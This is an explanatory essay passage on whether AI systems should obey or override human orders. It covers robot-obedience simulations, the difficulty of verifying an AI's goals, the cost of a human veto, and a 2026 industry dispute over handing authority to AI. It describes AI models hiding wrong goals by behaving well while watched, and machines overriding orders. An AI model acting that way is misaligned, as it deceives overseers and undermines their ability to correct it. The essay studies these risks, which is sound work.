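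A robot with the wrong model of what people want can do worse than one that simply obeys. Suppose an airline dispatcher chooses one of two routes for each of 100 flights, and makes 10 slips. A computer that has learned what the dispatcher cares about can correct all 10. But suppose the computer's model includes only time and fuel, while the dispatcher also sends 20 flights the long way round a town to let people sleep. The computer treats these detours as slips too, so it overrides 30 orders, correcting 10 and spoiling 20. Only 80 flights take the right route, compared with 90 if it had obeyed. Observing more orders would not help, since the computer would only become more confident about the relative importance of time and fuel. The residents' sleep is like the broken leg in Meehl's example, a decisive fact that the formula leaves out.

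In simulations by Milli and colleagues, robots whose models lacked some of the things people cared about disobeyed too often, and could do worse than obedient ones. Robots whose models included extra, irrelevant things were more obedient than they needed to be, but still did better than robots that always obeyed. A designer who is unsure what to include in the model should therefore include too much rather than too little.

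They also devised a test for missing features. During a trial period, the robot obeys every order and checks each one separately to see whether any set of preferences in its model could explain it. If many orders have no explanation, the model probably lacks a feature and the robot should go on obeying. In the example, a wish to save time or fuel cannot explain a route that wastes both, so the night detours would suggest that a feature is missing. In simulations with a trial of ten orders, the test improved results when features were missing and did not worsen them otherwise.

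Milli and colleagues conclude that machines should eventually decide which orders to follow, but that for now designers should make them err on the side of obedience. They assume that preferences are a weighted sum of features and that the robot is trying to satisfy them. The test can therefore expose an incomplete model of what people want, but it does not protect against a machine pursuing something else.

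### Goals that nobody can yet verify

The main argument for letting people override a better-informed machine is that people cannot yet verify its goals. Developers train a modern AI model on examples and feedback rather than writing its goals into it, and then judge from its behaviour what it has learned. They would expect good behaviour from a model with the intended goals, but also from a model with other goals that benefits from behaving well while people are watching.

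Testing a model helps only if a model with wrong goals would be likely to fail. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that a model's goals are wrong, and that a model with the right goals always passes. If a model with wrong goals would pass nine times out of ten, a pass lowers the chance only to about 4.5 per cent. If it would pass one time in a hundred, a pass lowers the chance to about 0.05 per cent. An airline can safely let a biased captain decide how much fuel to carry because it knows roughly how biased he is, but nobody can provide a similar estimate for an AI model.

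Developers have accepted much of this argument in the documents that describe how their models should behave. In the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude to give very high priority to not undermining appropriate human oversight, because training is imperfect and people have a limited ability to verify a model's motives and reasoning. Anthropic also asks that this priority not depend on Claude's uncertainty about its own judgement. This is meant to avoid the weakness in the off-switch game, where a robot stops waiting once it is confident enough. A 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec likewise rules out self-preservation and avoiding shutdown as goals.

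Under the constitution, Claude may object to an instruction and refuse to carry it out, but should not lie, sabotage work or resist people who try to stop or retrain it. The word "control" tends to blur this distinction between having every order obeyed and being able to stop the machine. A machine that refuses a mistaken order can bring some of the benefit that Milli and colleagues describe, while people can still switch it off. These documents state what the companies intend, and a model may not behave as intended.

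An override also has a cost, because people will use it to refuse good decisions. Suppose a machine makes 10,000 decisions a year, each worth 10, and that people with a veto wrongly refuse 2 per cent of them, at a loss of 2,000. Whether the veto is worthwhile depends on how much harm the machine would do if its goals were wrong, and on how much of that harm people would recognise in time:

| Harm if the goals are wrong | Share of the harm that the veto prevents | The veto pays if the chance of wrong goals is above |
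|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 50% | 40% |
| 1,000,000 | 50% | 0.4% |
| 1,000,000 | 1% | 20% |

Even a small doubt about the machine's goals justifies the veto when the possible loss is a million, but it is too little reason to refuse hundreds of good decisions when the possible loss is 10,000, as in a narrow task where people can undo most mistakes. The last row describes supervisors who cannot follow the machine's reasoning, the position Bainbridge called impossible. They lose just as much by refusing good decisions but prevent very little harm.

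The veto loses much less if people review only the decisions that could do serious harm. If 100 of the 10,000 decisions carry nearly all the danger, wrongly refusing 2 per cent of those loses only 20. The veto is then worthwhile at a hundredth of the chance in the table. This requires a reliable way to pick out the 100, and the machine should not be the only one choosing them.

The verification argument applies only while researchers cannot reliably check a machine's goals. If they learn to do so, refusing to let the machine decide becomes harder to defend, since it could have made some medical treatments or car journeys safer.

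### The dispute of November 2026

In October 2026, Dean Ball, head of strategic futures at OpenAI, gave a lecture at Harvard about what he called the AI industry's "silent consensus" that machines will replace people as the driving force of society. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) reports that Ball thought people in the industry shared this expectation because it seemed inevitable, not because they agreed it was good. OpenAI published a version of the lecture as *The Silent Consensus* (Ball, 2026), with a statement that the views were the author's own. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) describes a conversation with someone at a large AI company who expected a benevolent AI to rule humanity. This person would have preferred a different outcome, but thought this one was better than everyone dying.

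The argument became a public dispute between companies on 25 November. *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026), published in Axios, reported that some Anthropic employees believed humanity would, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. According to the article, they argue that once AI can demonstrably cure diseases or prevent disasters better than any person, refusing it control becomes irrational and perhaps unethical. Supporters cite self-driving cars, arguing that people should drive much less once statistics show that the cars are safer.

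This argument adds the harm done by refusal to the 1951 rule, and it is strong for cars. Anyone can count crashes, nearly everyone wants fewer of them, and a city can take a bad system off the road. The argument is weaker for decisions with no agreed measure of success. People can use statistics to show that a machine is better at avoiding crashes, but not that it is better at choosing how to divide a country's spending between roads and schools.

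Executives at other companies opposed a handover without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wanted people "to have the agency over the future". Critics told Mills that giving up some decisions would gradually lead humanity to give up free will.

Mills also quoted earlier remarks by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. In February 2026, Amodei said of "life-critical, safety-critical cases" that "we really want to turn it over" to AI. He also said there would be many cases in which people should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions. A 2024 essay by Amodei described one possible future economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they judge worth rewarding in people, perhaps by a method derived from human values.

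Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted to surrender human free will. Castro (2026) reported in Newsweek, in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, that he distinguished between AI governing society and AI completing a particular task from start to finish. He wanted AI to remain subject to legitimate democratic processes, and compared rule by AI to autocracy, which would be wrong even if it were more efficient. In *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*, Constantin (2026) quotes him calling the transfer of governance to AI "a terrible idea".

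Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, said that more automation is often clearly desirable in tasks such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug and writing software, and that it will save many lives (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*). But he thought companies might need to slow or stop some uses to protect jobs, and to limit how far AI develops more powerful AI by itself. According to *阿莫迪否认主张把自由意志交给AI* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, he also said people may want to take part in some activities even when AI does them better, so that they continue to understand and control important matters.

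Amodei's distinction fits the split between facts and wants. Choosing which ambulance should answer a call is a task, and a computer with every vehicle's position can probably do it best. Whether a city should accept slower ambulances so that remote villages get faster ones is a question of government. The computer can work out the consequences of each policy, but no sensor can measure which one people ought to prefer. Amodei's argument from legitimacy, unlike the verification argument, would still apply to a machine whose goals everyone had checked, because being best informed does not give anyone a right to rule.

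The line between tasks and government is harder to maintain in practice. An official who approves whatever a computer proposes has formal authority but little real authority, so a government that automates enough separate tasks could hand over much of its power without deciding to. Castro discusses the dispute alongside a warning from the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who fears that within twenty years people will no longer understand finance, politics or science. Building the next AI model is also a task, yet Amodei wants limits on it because AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it. That exception suggests a better test would be whether people could still notice a bad result and reverse it.

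Commentators disagreed about whether the denial was convincing. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) noted that Amodei did not address his earlier remarks. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, argued that support for a handover is a reasonable inference from Amodei's writing, and that other Anthropic leaders have been much more explicit. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, found the denial consistent with Amodei's other public statements. Amodei's February remark fits his distinction, since it concerned particular kinds of decision. His passage about distributing resources is closer to governing, although he offered it only as a possibility. None of this settles what Anthropic's employees believe. Mills relied on unnamed sources for his account of their views. Axios stood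 by the report, and Anthropic replied that it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

Amodei also accused rivals of repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products". The accusation has some merit, since all the large companies sell systems that complete longer and longer tasks with less supervision. Altman had also called a gradual handover a "terrible idea", and Castro suggests that the executives may differ less in practice than in rhetoric.

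In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, explains that the limits could loosen as safety techniques and human abilities improve, and that companies would have to show that their safeguards work before crossing each new threshold. Altman and Brockman argue that even a perfectly aligned AI, one with exactly the goals people intended, may be beyond human control if it is far beyond human understanding.

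The proposal would keep the gap in knowledge small enough for people to remain competent judges, but people would forgo whatever a more capable machine would have discovered or decided well. Rival companies would also have to agree on how to measure the gap. Mowshowitz doubts that any company has a workable plan for keeping people in charge of superintelligent machines. He knows of only one alternative less bad than handing over control, which is not to build such machines.
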